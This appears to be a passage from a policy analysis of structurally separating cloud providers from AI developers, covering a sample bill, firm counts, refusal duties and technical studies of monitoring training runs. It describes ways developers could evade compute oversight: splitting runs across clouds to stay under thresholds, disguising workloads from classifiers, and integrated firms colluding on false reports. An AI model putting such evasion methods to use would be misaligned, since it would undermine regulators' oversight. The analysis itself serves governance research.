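The cost argument leaves out how firms respond to supervision. Vipra and Korinek expect the high stakes in a concentrated market to increase lobbying and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. They report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that provide the models. A large firm can also try to outlast its regulator in court. Railroads were still disputing the meaning of the commodities clause in the Supreme Court nine years after Congress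 passed it.

The evidence for capture consists mostly of such episodes. They show that large firms lobby, but not that twenty smaller clouds would have less influence, especially if they formed a trade association. Vipra and Korinek themselves note that smaller technology companies have used rivalry with China to seek government favours. A split might help in a narrower way, because separate clouds and developers would sometimes want different rules, and each would then have a reason to challenge what the other told the regulator.

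A regulator may also be unable to use its strongest penalty, closing a large cloud. Vipra and Korinek warn that losing access to a widely used model could be catastrophic for businesses built on it, and closing a large cloud would probably hurt many more. Sastry and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as capping how much compute a customer may use or requiring an audit before a large deployment. These measures restrict a cloud's customers and would do little to penalise a cloud that breaks the rules itself. A neutral cloud the size of Google's would be about as hard to close as Google's is now. Separation would make it simpler to penalise the lab alone, though a regulator could also leave an integrated firm's cloud open and order the firm to stop training a model.

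Large firms control much of the information a regulator needs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring through compute providers depends on their cooperation, and suggests surveillance and inspections as further methods. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so a regulator that could not rely on Google's records would need another way to monitor that share.

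Outside researchers would struggle to fill gaps in oversight. *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), an AI Now Institute submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites a finding that the largest comparable model built entirely by academics used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with the compute also set the agenda for what developers build and evaluate.

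Chips that officials can easily count and withhold are useful to anyone who wants control, for good purposes or bad. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* makes this point, treating excludability and concentration as levers for state and corporate control. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, discuss how market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable. Sastry and colleagues accept that centralised control of compute could help governments suppress dissent and help companies make the state serve their interests, although they saw no sign that compute providers were using their position politically. Separation would end the largest firms' combined control of chips and models, but it would do much less to restrain a government, which could probably make ten cloud providers cut off a developer almost as easily as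 five.

Concentration among cloud providers has not prevented developers from racing either. Vipra and Korinek give the usual safety argument for concentration, that competitive pressure leads developers to skimp on safety research. They also give the counterargument that dominant firms' higher profits let them build more powerful models sooner. Vipra and Myers West describe companies rushing to release systems without adequate testing in 2023, when three cloud providers already dominated the market. They add that these providers have an incentive to reserve scarce chips for their own models or for developers they have invested in. A small number of holders can therefore influence who takes part in the race without slowing it.

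Supporters of compute governance respond by proposing limits on its use. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, protect private information, review the controls regularly and restrict people in advance only where later penalties would not be enough. Heim and colleagues add judicial review, whistleblower protections and inspectors general. These limits mainly restrain governments. Vipra and Korinek address corporate power more directly. They propose that authorities keep the market open to new entrants and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. Although their paper reports the safety case for having few developers, its options include preventing cloud providers from investing in model developers, which is a form of structural separation.

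### A small number or a known list

Much of the argument for oversight through compute depends more on having a complete and current list of holders than on having a short one. A regulator that knows which fifty companies hold frontier compute can count their chips as accurately as it could for five, though this would cost more. Chip makers' sales records could supply most of the names. Refusing service can also work with fifty cloud providers if all of them have the same duty to refuse, but it can fail even with five if the law doesn't cover a sixth.

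Smuggling already makes any list of compute holders incomplete, and a separate Chinese supply chain would make it more so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls on compute would probably give rival countries another reason to build their own supply chains.

A list of frontier developers may be harder to keep current than to compile. Sastry and colleagues referred to tens of organisations at the frontier of AI development in early 2024, and INET's *Neural Network Effects* counted at least 14 companies that October. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. Most of this variation probably comes from different definitions of the frontier. A law based on the number of frontier developers would also need to define it.

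Goldstein and Salib argue that developers of open models match the frontier about six months later, at a fraction of the cost. They set the cloud market aside, but their argument implies that if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, the number of developers that can reach that level will keep growing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that overseers may have to monitor more compute over time, as dangerous activities come to need less of it. Sastry and colleagues argue, however, that the most capable models will still come from a few developers as long as extra compute brings better results. This concentration helps overseers with dangers that first appear at the frontier, but only until other developers catch up.

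Developers can also improve results by using more compute when they run a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses requiring clouds to report unusually large amounts of inference. According to the paper, this would likely be more intrusive than monitoring training, because clouds would have to learn something about what their customers were doing, and probably less effective.

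The number of clouds can matter even when the regulator knows them all. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe training methods that make it easier to spread one training run over several clusters because they need less communication between chips. They warn that this increases the risk of compute structuring, in which a developer divides its work to stay below a legal threshold. If each cloud reported only customers that used at least 10^26 operations, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 at two clouds without appearing in any report, and almost 10^27 at ten. A regulator could close this gap by collecting reports on smaller jobs and adding them up by customer, but this would mean more paperwork and less privacy. Moving Google's lab into a separate company would not change the number of clouds, so the gap would stay the same size. Dividing Google's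 cloud into two would widen it by another 10^26 operations.

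## What the separation proposals say, and how many firms each would leave to supervise

Most proposals to separate clouds from AI developers state the principle and leave the drafting to legislators, but Ramzanali's September 2025 blueprint, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, includes a complete sample bill. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wrote it partly to show that Congress could regulate such a technical industry. The bill's wording determines which companies would have to split, which of the resulting companies could keep the chips, and when a cloud could turn a customer away.

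### The line between clouds and AI

The bill uses three standard categories of cloud service. Infrastructure as a service rents out processors, storage and networks. Platform as a service gives customers the tools to run their own programs without managing the underlying machines. Software as a service provides finished programs, such as email, over the internet. The bill would bar a company that offers infrastructure or platform services from owning, controlling or having a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software services. The company could still use AI to improve its own cloud if it did not offer that AI to customers.

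This would separate more than compute and models. Oracle would have to give up the business software it sells over the internet, although it is not a leading model developer. Cloud providers would also have to stop reselling other companies' models. Microsoft, which now sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, would have to stop, and OpenAI or another firm would have to rent the chips and sell the service itself. A regulator could then identify the user more easily, but it might also have new companies to watch, such as firms that rent chips to run open-weight models for others.

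The bill could cover some developers by accident. Selling access to a model probably does not make a developer a cloud provider, but a developer that also hosted its customers' own programs, such as AI agents, might be offering a platform service. If so, it would have to give up either that service or its models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have six months to publish a description of common infrastructure and platform products, which might settle some of these cases.

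The bill does not restrict chip design, even though Ramzanali lists the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design among those companies' conflicts of interest. The bill therefore leaves open whether Google's TPU business would go with its cloud business or its AI business.

### Stakes, shared staff and the deadline

Under the bill, an owner controls a company if it holds at least 25% of the shares, profits, assets or board seats, or if it holds less but can direct important decisions. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% in March 2026, is above the 25% threshold. Google's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali puts at 14%, is below it, but the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as the ability to affect a company's strategic decisions or access its competitively sensitive information. These tests are much clearer than the wording of the railroads' commodities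 clause.

The bill's wording on sensitive information is too broad, however. Every cloud provider can see how much compute its customers use, and a developer's rivals would like to know that. Read literally, the bill would give Oracle a beneficial interest in OpenAI because it hosts OpenAI's models. Courts would probably reject that reading, since it would stop cloud providers from serving developers at all, but the definition would be easy to fix beforehand.

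The ban also applies to anyone who owns or controls a cloud. If SpaceX gave its shareholders shares in a new cloud company, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, would probably control both and have to give one up. Nvidia could face a similar choice if its investments in CoreWeave and OpenAI give it influence or inside information.

Nobody could work simultaneously for a cloud provider and the business it had to leave. This ban would prevent the kind of shared leadership that the Supreme Court found in the 1915 railroad case. Because the ban covers contractors as well as directors and employees, it might also stop an outside auditor from working for both companies. Few people know how to audit frontier training, so a regulator that relied on private auditors would want an exemption.

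Companies would have to separate within 12 months of enactment, whether or not NIST had finished its report. That is very little time to divide a company the size of Google, and the bill provides no extension. The nondiscrimination rules have no such delay, so for up to a year Google's cloud would have to give its own lab the same terms as similarly placed outside customers while both were still part of one company.

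### Companies that keep their compute to themselves

Ramzanali's proposal excludes private clouds, meaning companies that use only their own computing infrastructure. He argues that companies of all sizes have such infrastructure and that it does not distort the market. He acknowledges that this exclusion lets a developer remain vertically integrated by building its own data centers, and he names Meta as an example. He does not exempt small clouds, because he thinks few small businesses compete in this market and new entrants should meet the same standards.

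Meta may soon enter the cloud market. On 1 July 2026, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026) described plans to sell spare capacity, though Meta could still change them. Later that month, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta might supply Anthropic. On 29 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed to analysts that the company planned to enter the cloud business, but said he saw more value in selling Meta's own AI services (Fortune, 2026). Meta had not opened a cloud business by that date. If it had to choose between renting out chips and developing models, it would presumably keep the models.

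SpaceX could make the same choice after the fact. It can end its May agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, well within the 12-month deadline. If it stopped renting out compute altogether, it could keep both its chips and its models. Anthropic and Google would have to find capacity elsewhere, and regulators would still have an integrated firm to supervise.

SpaceX might not need to stop leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The bill adopts NIST's definition of cloud computing, which refers to on-demand access to "a shared pool" of resources that customers can obtain with little involvement from the provider. Anthropic leases the whole data center, which is not obviously cloud computing under that definition. If a court ruled that it isn't, an integrated firm could lease entire data centers to its rivals without having to split. To cover these leases, drafters would have to include them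 explicitly.

### Reasons for separation and the objections

Ramzanali takes six reasons for separation from Khan's 2019 article. Separation removes conflicts of interest, stops a company from using profits in one market to extend its dominance into another, and limits the concentration of power. It can also make an industry more resilient and more diverse, and it is easier for officials to administer than rules of conduct. Conflicts of interest bear most directly on whether a cloud provider would report its customers impartially. If separation increased diversity by producing more independent companies, overseers would have more companies to supervise.

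Ramzanali writes that Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, along with writers at the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, have all discussed or recommended separation, nondiscrimination, and rules that make it easier to move between clouds. The agreement among these proposals and his own is not fully independent, since Ramzanali thanks Sitaraman and AI Now's Sarah Myers West for comments on his blueprint. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* differs from that blueprint in two ways that affect oversight. It would make only the dominant technology companies divest their clouds, and it would create a dedicated regulator to audit and stress-test cloud infrastructure. Ramzanali would leave enforcement of the competition rules to the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

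American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that the present market structure lowers costs and makes firms more efficient, and that aggressive regulation could take those benefits away from consumers. It proposes applying existing antitrust law to specific practices instead. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* also rejects separation, arguing that it would not solve any problems.

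There is an economic reason to expect higher prices after a split. Suppose a single company owns the chips and sells an AI service, each unit costs it $2 to supply, and customers buy 10 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. It earns the most by charging $6 and selling 4 units. If the cloud and the developer are separate monopolies, the cloud charges the developer $6, the developer charges customers $8, and sales fall to 2 units. The price rises because each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales that the other loses.

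The real effect would be smaller, because clouds compete with one another and developers can negotiate. A developer could also pay a large fixed sum and then a low price for each additional unit, which would keep the cloud's margin from affecting the developer's own pricing decisions. The blueprint's ban on volume discounts might make such contracts unlawful and so increase the cost of separation.

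Supporters reply that separation can help innovation. Ramzanali cites a claim that antitrust actions against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft benefited the computer industry. These cases are weak precedents for a split because only AT&T was broken up. He also argues that shareholders might gain, partly because some customers hesitate to buy cloud services from a competitor. That hesitation cannot be very strong while chips are scarce, since Anthropic rents from Google and Google rents from SpaceX.

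### Bills in Congress

Two earlier, more general bills, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, would have restricted conflicts of interest at large digital platforms, with the Federal Trade Commission deciding case by case. Neither became law, but Ramzanali thinks both would probably have applied to Amazon, Microsoft and Google's ownership of their clouds.

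No bill introduced in 2026 appears to require a split between clouds and AI developers. The closest proposal is the framework Representative Jayapal put forward in December. Other bills on AI and the cloud have different purposes. The law firm Steptoe included the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025 in its March 2026 list of federal AI bills. The 2024 version would have required the Defense Department to consider using several clouds where feasible. Axios' *Gottheimer and Moolenaar roll out AI cloud security bill* (2026) reported that two House members put forward a bill on AI cloud security in June 2026.

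### From nine firms to thirteen

Nine large companies illustrate how separation would affect the number of firms. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Meta are integrated firms, which both hold frontier compute and develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers, and Oracle and CoreWeave are cloud providers. Seven of the nine therefore hold frontier compute, not counting Anthropic's planned data center leases, and seven develop models.

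Suppose that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX each split into a cloud company that takes all the chips and a company that keeps the lab. There are still seven holders and seven developers, but only Meta does both, so the total is 7 + 7 − 1 = 13. A regulator responsible only for compute holders would have seven firms to supervise before and after the split, and so would one responsible only for developers. A regulator that deals with whole companies would have thirteen instead of nine.

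Different rules give different totals:

| Rule | Groups that split | Firms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination duty without separation | None | 9 |
| Separation of the three largest clouds | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 12 |
| Separation of every company that rents out compute | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX | 13 |
| The same rule after Meta opens a cloud | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX, Meta | 14 |

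Open Markets' proposal would probably produce twelve firms, depending on which companies the law treated as dominant. The blueprint would produce thirteen if SpaceX keeps its leases and they count as cloud computing. If the eventual law applied to owning AI infrastructure as well as renting it out, Jayapal's framework could produce fourteen, even if Meta never rented out a chip. Under the blueprint, Oracle's software business would become an additional company, but an AI regulator would have little reason to supervise it unless it developed frontier models.

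Separation would probably add less supervisory work than these totals suggest. If each firm took up 4 staff-years before any real scrutiny began, as in the earlier hypothetical example, this fixed workload would rise from 36 staff-years to 52. But at an integrated firm, the regulator's staff have to understand both a cloud and a lab. If the fixed workload applied to each business separately, there would be fourteen businesses to cover both before and after the split, and the total would not change.

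The largest clouds would also remain as large as before, because removing their AI labs would not move any outside customers to a smaller cloud. Nor would the split immediately change which chips and data centers an inspector would have to visit. Amazon has 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Issues in Science and Technology, so a regulator could still reach more than 60% of the market through three companies.

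### How the count could change later

The assumption that the clouds take all the chips is doubtful. Because the blueprint excludes private clouds, a lab's new company could keep any data centers it used only for itself. If Google divided its 5 million H100-equivalents according to its cloud division's current share, about half, each company would have about 2.5 million. That is more than any other firm owned at the end of 2025, except Microsoft and possibly Amazon. If all four labs kept some chips, there would be eleven holders instead of seven, but still thirteen firms.

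A lab that began with no chips might also build its own data centers. Anthropic is already trying to depend less on clouds, and a lab that had just lost its parent's compute would have a similar reason to. It could not easily sell spare capacity, though, because that would make it a cloud provider. This might discourage it from building more than it needed, or encourage it to sign long leases instead.

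New clouds and developers could also enter the market, as most supporters of separation want. The blueprint would help them by banning fees for moving data out of a cloud and by requiring clouds to work together. Ramzanali gives the example of a life science company that stores its data at Amazon, analyses it at Microsoft, trains models at CoreWeave and runs them at Google. It would use four clouds where it might now use one, and only CoreWeave would see the training.

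The number of supply links can therefore grow even when the number of firms does not. A supply link here is a pairing of a compute holder with a developer that uses its chips, including a lab that uses its own company's chips. The nine companies have 19 known links among them so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have five suppliers each, Meta uses its own chips and those of three other companies, Google uses its own and SpaceX's, and the labs at Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX use their own companies' chips.

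Five of these 19 links are internal. If four integrated firms split and each lab rented from its former parent, there would still be 19 links, but 18 of them would be contracts between separate companies. If the four labs also kept some chips of their own, the total would be 23. These figures leave out smaller clouds and companies that rent capacity to sublet it.

A contract gives a regulator better evidence than an internal decision does. When Google moves chips from its search engine to Gemini, the only records are the ones Google chooses to keep. A separate cloud would have to agree on a price and quantity with the lab, then send invoices. A regulator could compare the cloud's records with the lab's and investigate any difference, but only if it had the legal power to demand both. Under the blueprint, clouds would have to publish their prices and their policies for allocating scarce capacity,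 but not how much each customer used.

### When a cloud may refuse a customer

Oversight through compute depends on clouds refusing some customers, and neutrality rules limit their ability to do so. How much the two conflict depends on the type of neutrality rule. A duty to deal requires a company to serve everyone who asks, while a nondiscrimination duty lets it refuse a customer if it would also refuse anyone else in the same position. Open Markets Institute wants clouds to be open to "all comers" on nondiscriminatory terms, which sounds like a duty to deal. The blueprint's bill bans only discrimination among "similarly situated" users in access, price and quality of service.

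In the explanatory part of the blueprint, Ramzanali applies this protection to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill omits those words. It only requires cloud providers to publish their policies on denying service, without specifying which grounds are acceptable.

A cloud provider should still be able to refuse customers when another law requires it, because the bill does not limit the application of any other law. The provider could therefore comply with the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. It could probably also refuse anyone who failed a required identity check, since that person is not in the same position as a customer who passed.

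Refusals based on a cloud's own judgment carry more risk. Suppose two start-ups each ask for 20,000 chips for a month, and one will not say what it plans to train. If the cloud has published a rule that every customer of that size must answer, it has a good defence for refusing. If the start-up answers but the cloud's staff do not believe it, the start-up can argue that it was in the same position as its rival. Under the bill, it could sue for three times its losses plus legal fees. Only companies controlled by foreign adversaries would lose the right to sue. The bill creates no such liability for a cloud that serves a dangerous customer, so a cautious legal department would often advise accepting the business.

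Monitoring raises a similar problem. To stop clouds from copying their customers' products, the bill prohibits them from using private information about a customer's activity for business decisions other than providing or improving cloud services. Usage records are among a cloud's main evidence of a large training run. A cloud could argue that deciding whom to serve is part of providing the service, but a voluntary report to the authorities is harder to fit into that exception. Congress could remove the doubt by restoring the words "lawful and reasonable use" and protecting checks, refusals and reports made in good faith under a cloud's published policy.

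The blueprint also includes a limited KYC duty. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to complete its 2024 proposal for checking the identity of foreign customers, after removing the requirement to report the training of large AI models. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups had objected that this requirement was impractical and did not reflect proven risks. Without that requirement, a newly independent American lab could rent enough compute for a frontier training run, and the blueprint would not require its cloud provider to check the lab's identity or report the run. Separation might make the provider more willing to report, but another law would have to require the report.

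## What a cloud provider can observe about a customer's model: the technical studies

A law requiring cloud providers to report large training runs can work only if the providers can recognise them. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors (2024), argues that they can, largely from records they already keep. It drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. Researchers have since measured how much a chip's routine readings reveal about its workload and proposed procedures for auditing clouds.

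### Four roles for a provider

The paper describes four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who its customers are and how much compute they use. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their stated use matches the activity on its machines. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules. Reporting to the government is separate from these roles. A provider might hand over records only in response to a warrant, or a law might require it to report every very large training run.

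Providers already keep detailed records and can already close an account. Their security can stop opportunistic attackers, but not a government's hackers. They can block one particular model without disrupting the customer's other work only if they look at the customer's code or data. Verification is harder than keeping records but easier than this selective blocking, and most of the later technical work concerns it.

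### The records a provider keeps

| Type of record | Examples | What it indicates | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, but customers can give false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Yes |
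| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | How much compute the customer really used, and for what kind of work | Some do |
| Contents | Code, data, training settings | What the customer is building | No, by design |

In 2024 a large training run had a fairly distinctive pattern. It occupied tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network, kept them almost constantly busy, and exchanged little data with the outside internet. A model that serves the public, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users constantly.

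How much a provider can see also depends on the type of rental. Usually the provider runs a layer of software underneath the customer's. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the machines, and the provider controls only the network. A company that leased out a whole data center on those terms could still measure power and network traffic, but readings from inside the machines would probably have to come from the customer.

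### Estimating compute from a bill

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which a cloud calculates each customer's compute with a simple formula:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. That is 28.8 million chip-hours, or about 1.04 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so the customer could have performed at most 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold in the former US executive order. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. At a more realistic utilisation of 35%, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, well below the US threshold but above the EU's 10^25.

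A provider can calculate the first of these totals from the customer's bill alone, and *Governing Through the Cloud* calls it a theoretical estimate. Because it is an upper bound, it can show that a customer stayed below a threshold. To calculate the second, the provider has to measure how busy the chips were. Without that measurement, it can assume a typical utilisation or infer it from power use, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but a customer near a threshold could reasonably dispute the result.

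A cloud provider that does not know which number format a customer used could also be wrong by a factor of two, because an H100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The 2024 paper says in its own example that around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation take 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, but by the formula they would take about 57 days.

A limit on capacity, such as the one in the November 2026 export rule, avoids most of these difficulties because the cloud provider has to know how many chips of each type a customer can use, but not how heavily the customer used them.

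### Telling training from other work

A customer's total compute use does not show whether they trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or answered questions from the public. Distinguishing between these is called workload classification. In 2024, the evidence on it came mainly from academic computing. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. *Governing Through the Cloud* doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations. It also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

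In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did so two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code or data. On kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged above 90% but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

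The classifier also flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. Because large training runs are rare, even this rate could make a large share of the flags false. If 50 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, then at the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950. More than a third of its flags would be false. A provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the customer about the job. The procedure in *Governing Through the Cloud* works this way. The customer first declares what it will use the chips for, the provider compares the declaration with its readings, and staff look into any mismatch.

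Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they do not show how well the method works on a frontier training run. At that scale, the rental itself would be evidence, since few customers rent 20,000 chips on one fast network for any other purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that number formats do not reliably distinguish training from inference, because developers have trained large models in low precision. It considers changes to a model's weights in memory a more promising sign, since training keeps updating the weights, but says that a way to monitor them could take up to three years to develop.

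According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's training compute. Generating such data means running a finished model, which a cloud provider would correctly classify as inference. Even a perfect classifier would therefore underestimate training compute as the EU defines it, while counting all of the customer's compute would usually overestimate it.

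Much better records exist for inference, but the cloud provider does not always hold them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the major model vendors already record how many tokens, or word fragments, go into and out of a model with each request. Amazon has these records when it sells access to a developer's model through its Bedrock service. If the developer rents chips and sells access itself, the developer has the records and Amazon can see only that the chips are in use. Ramzanali's bill would stop cloud providers from reselling models, so they would lose some of what they now know about how people use those models.

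### What a provider cannot see

A cloud provider cannot tell from these readings what data a developer trained on, how it designed the model, or whether it ran a safety test or what the test found. The former US executive order had a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cloud provider could have confirmed that a customer carried out a training run, but not that the run used mainly this kind of data.

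Cloud providers could in principle read their customers' files, but *Governing Through the Cloud* rejects this as unacceptable. It describes confidential computing as more promising, in which hardware isolates a customer's work so that even the provider's staff cannot read it. The same hardware could issue a signed statement that a particular test had run, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the idea of meters inside the chips that count operations. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such checks in commercial use. If they became reliable, it would matter less who owned the data center, because a regulator could trust the chip's signed statement without trusting the company.

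### Labs that supply themselves and labs that rent

Google can look up everything about its own models, including the data and the test results, but a regulator learns only what Google reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that when the provider and the developer are the same company, or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. It suggests whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. It also suggests using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships, and points out that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it. The main technical case for oversight through clouds therefore includes an argument for something close to structural separation, based on honest reporting rather than competition.

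However, the paper would apply the same duties to companies that supply compute to themselves, so oversight would not have to wait for cloud computing to be separated from AI development. This is partly why it uses the term "compute provider" rather than "cloud". If self-supply were exempt, a company could escape the rules by describing its use as internal or by not listing itself as a customer. The gap would be large, since labs that rely mainly on their own companies' chips account for about half of the five leading developers' compute.

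A separate cloud knows less about the model, but a regulator can compare its records with the developer's. The EU requires developers to document how they estimated their training compute, and they may do it from their hardware or from the model's design, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. An estimate from the design uses a rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total:

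training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the customer with 20,000 H100s reports that it trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate from the cloud's bill at 35% utilisation. If it instead reported 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, but the chips would have averaged less than 6% of their peak rate for two months. There might be an innocent explanation, such as other experiments on the same chips, but a regulator with access to the bill would know to ask about the gap. The comparison would be much less useful if the developer were also the cloud provider, because the same company would then supply both figures.

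Separation would also change who controls the software that reports a chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, which controls only its own programs, and an operator, which controls the whole machine, including that software. They conclude that a regulator can rely on an operator's readings only if the hardware prevents tampering. Google's lab is part of a company that operates the machines. If the lab became a customer of an independent cloud, it would be a tenant, and readings taken without tamper-proof hardware would be much better evidence. A lab that kept its own data centers would remain an operator.

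An outside instrument could substitute for an independent cloud provider's logs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings of ordinary AI and non-AI work. Their classifier used only power draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The step in which training updates the model's parameters was particularly easy to recognise. This method would let a regulator check an integrated firm without relying on the firm's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They have not shown that it works on other types of chip. Reading an independent cloud provider's logs would be far cheaper, if the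 provider passed them on honestly.

### Adding up several clouds

When a developer uses several clouds, somebody has to add up the compute used on each to find out whether the total passes a threshold. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, each cloud provider would add up the compute used by a customer's jobs, check the sum against the chip-hours it billed, and report to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau or an accredited auditor twice a year. They designed this for limits on how much compute foreign clouds may supply, but the same reports could support a threshold for training. Two reports a year would be slow for that purpose. A 60-day run that began in January would end about four months before a July report mentioned it.

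Adding up the clouds' figures is difficult because they may not be comparable. Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia's have different peak rates, and clouds may assume different levels of utilisation. *Training compute thresholds*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for standard methods. Reselling can also cause double counting. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them to a developer, the neocloud lists Microsoft as its customer and Microsoft lists the developer, so the same chip-hours appear under two names unless the reports identify resellers.

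Even a correct compute total may cover several models, and only the developer knows how to divide it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore proposes that developers produce itemised reports that an auditor can check. It also treats companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer. This rule would be useful after a break-up if, for example, two successor companies kept developing a model together.

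Avellar and Grunewald expect that cloud providers would also need to share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* supports such sharing but notes that it raises antitrust concerns, since rival providers would learn about each other's customers. Providers could avoid most of that problem by sending their figures to a regulator to add up. A split would add little to this work at first, since a lab that left its parent would become one more customer in the parent's reports.

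### Privacy and constitutional objections

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that monitoring frontier developers need not intrude much on privacy, because there are few of them and nearly all are companies, which data protection law protects less than individuals. Foreign customers may be more concerned about a US cloud that reports to the US government. For customers in allied countries, the paper suggests having the cloud report to the customer's own government instead.

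In the United States, the objections are constitutional, and *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines two of them. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts have generally held that it does not protect routine business records created when a customer deals with a company, such as the phone numbers a person dials. Lu concludes that billing data and usage logs probably fall into this category, while encrypted files probably do not.

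A cloud provider can also lose its status as a private party if it searches its customers' data mainly to help the government. Courts have accepted a law that requires Google to report child abuse images it knows about, partly because the law does not require Google to search for them. By the same reasoning, requiring providers to report chip-hours from existing bills looks legally safe, but requiring them to inspect training data does not. Workload classification is a less clear case. Many providers already collect the readings needed for it in order to run their services, but a classifier built only because a law required it would be easier to challenge.

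Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much compute it used. They might be stricter about a rule that made cloud providers judge whether a model could help criminals, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt customers' data would probably be unconstitutional. The best-known dispute on that point, over an iPhone the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock in 2016, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

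Since Lu wrote, a U.S. Supreme Court majority has held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carried out a search when they obtained phone location records from Google. ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Justice Kagan compared such records to emails, photographs and documents. A company's chip-hours reveal nothing comparable about anyone's private life, so Lu's conclusion about billing data probably still holds. But the government can no longer assume it may freely collect any record just because a technology company holds it.

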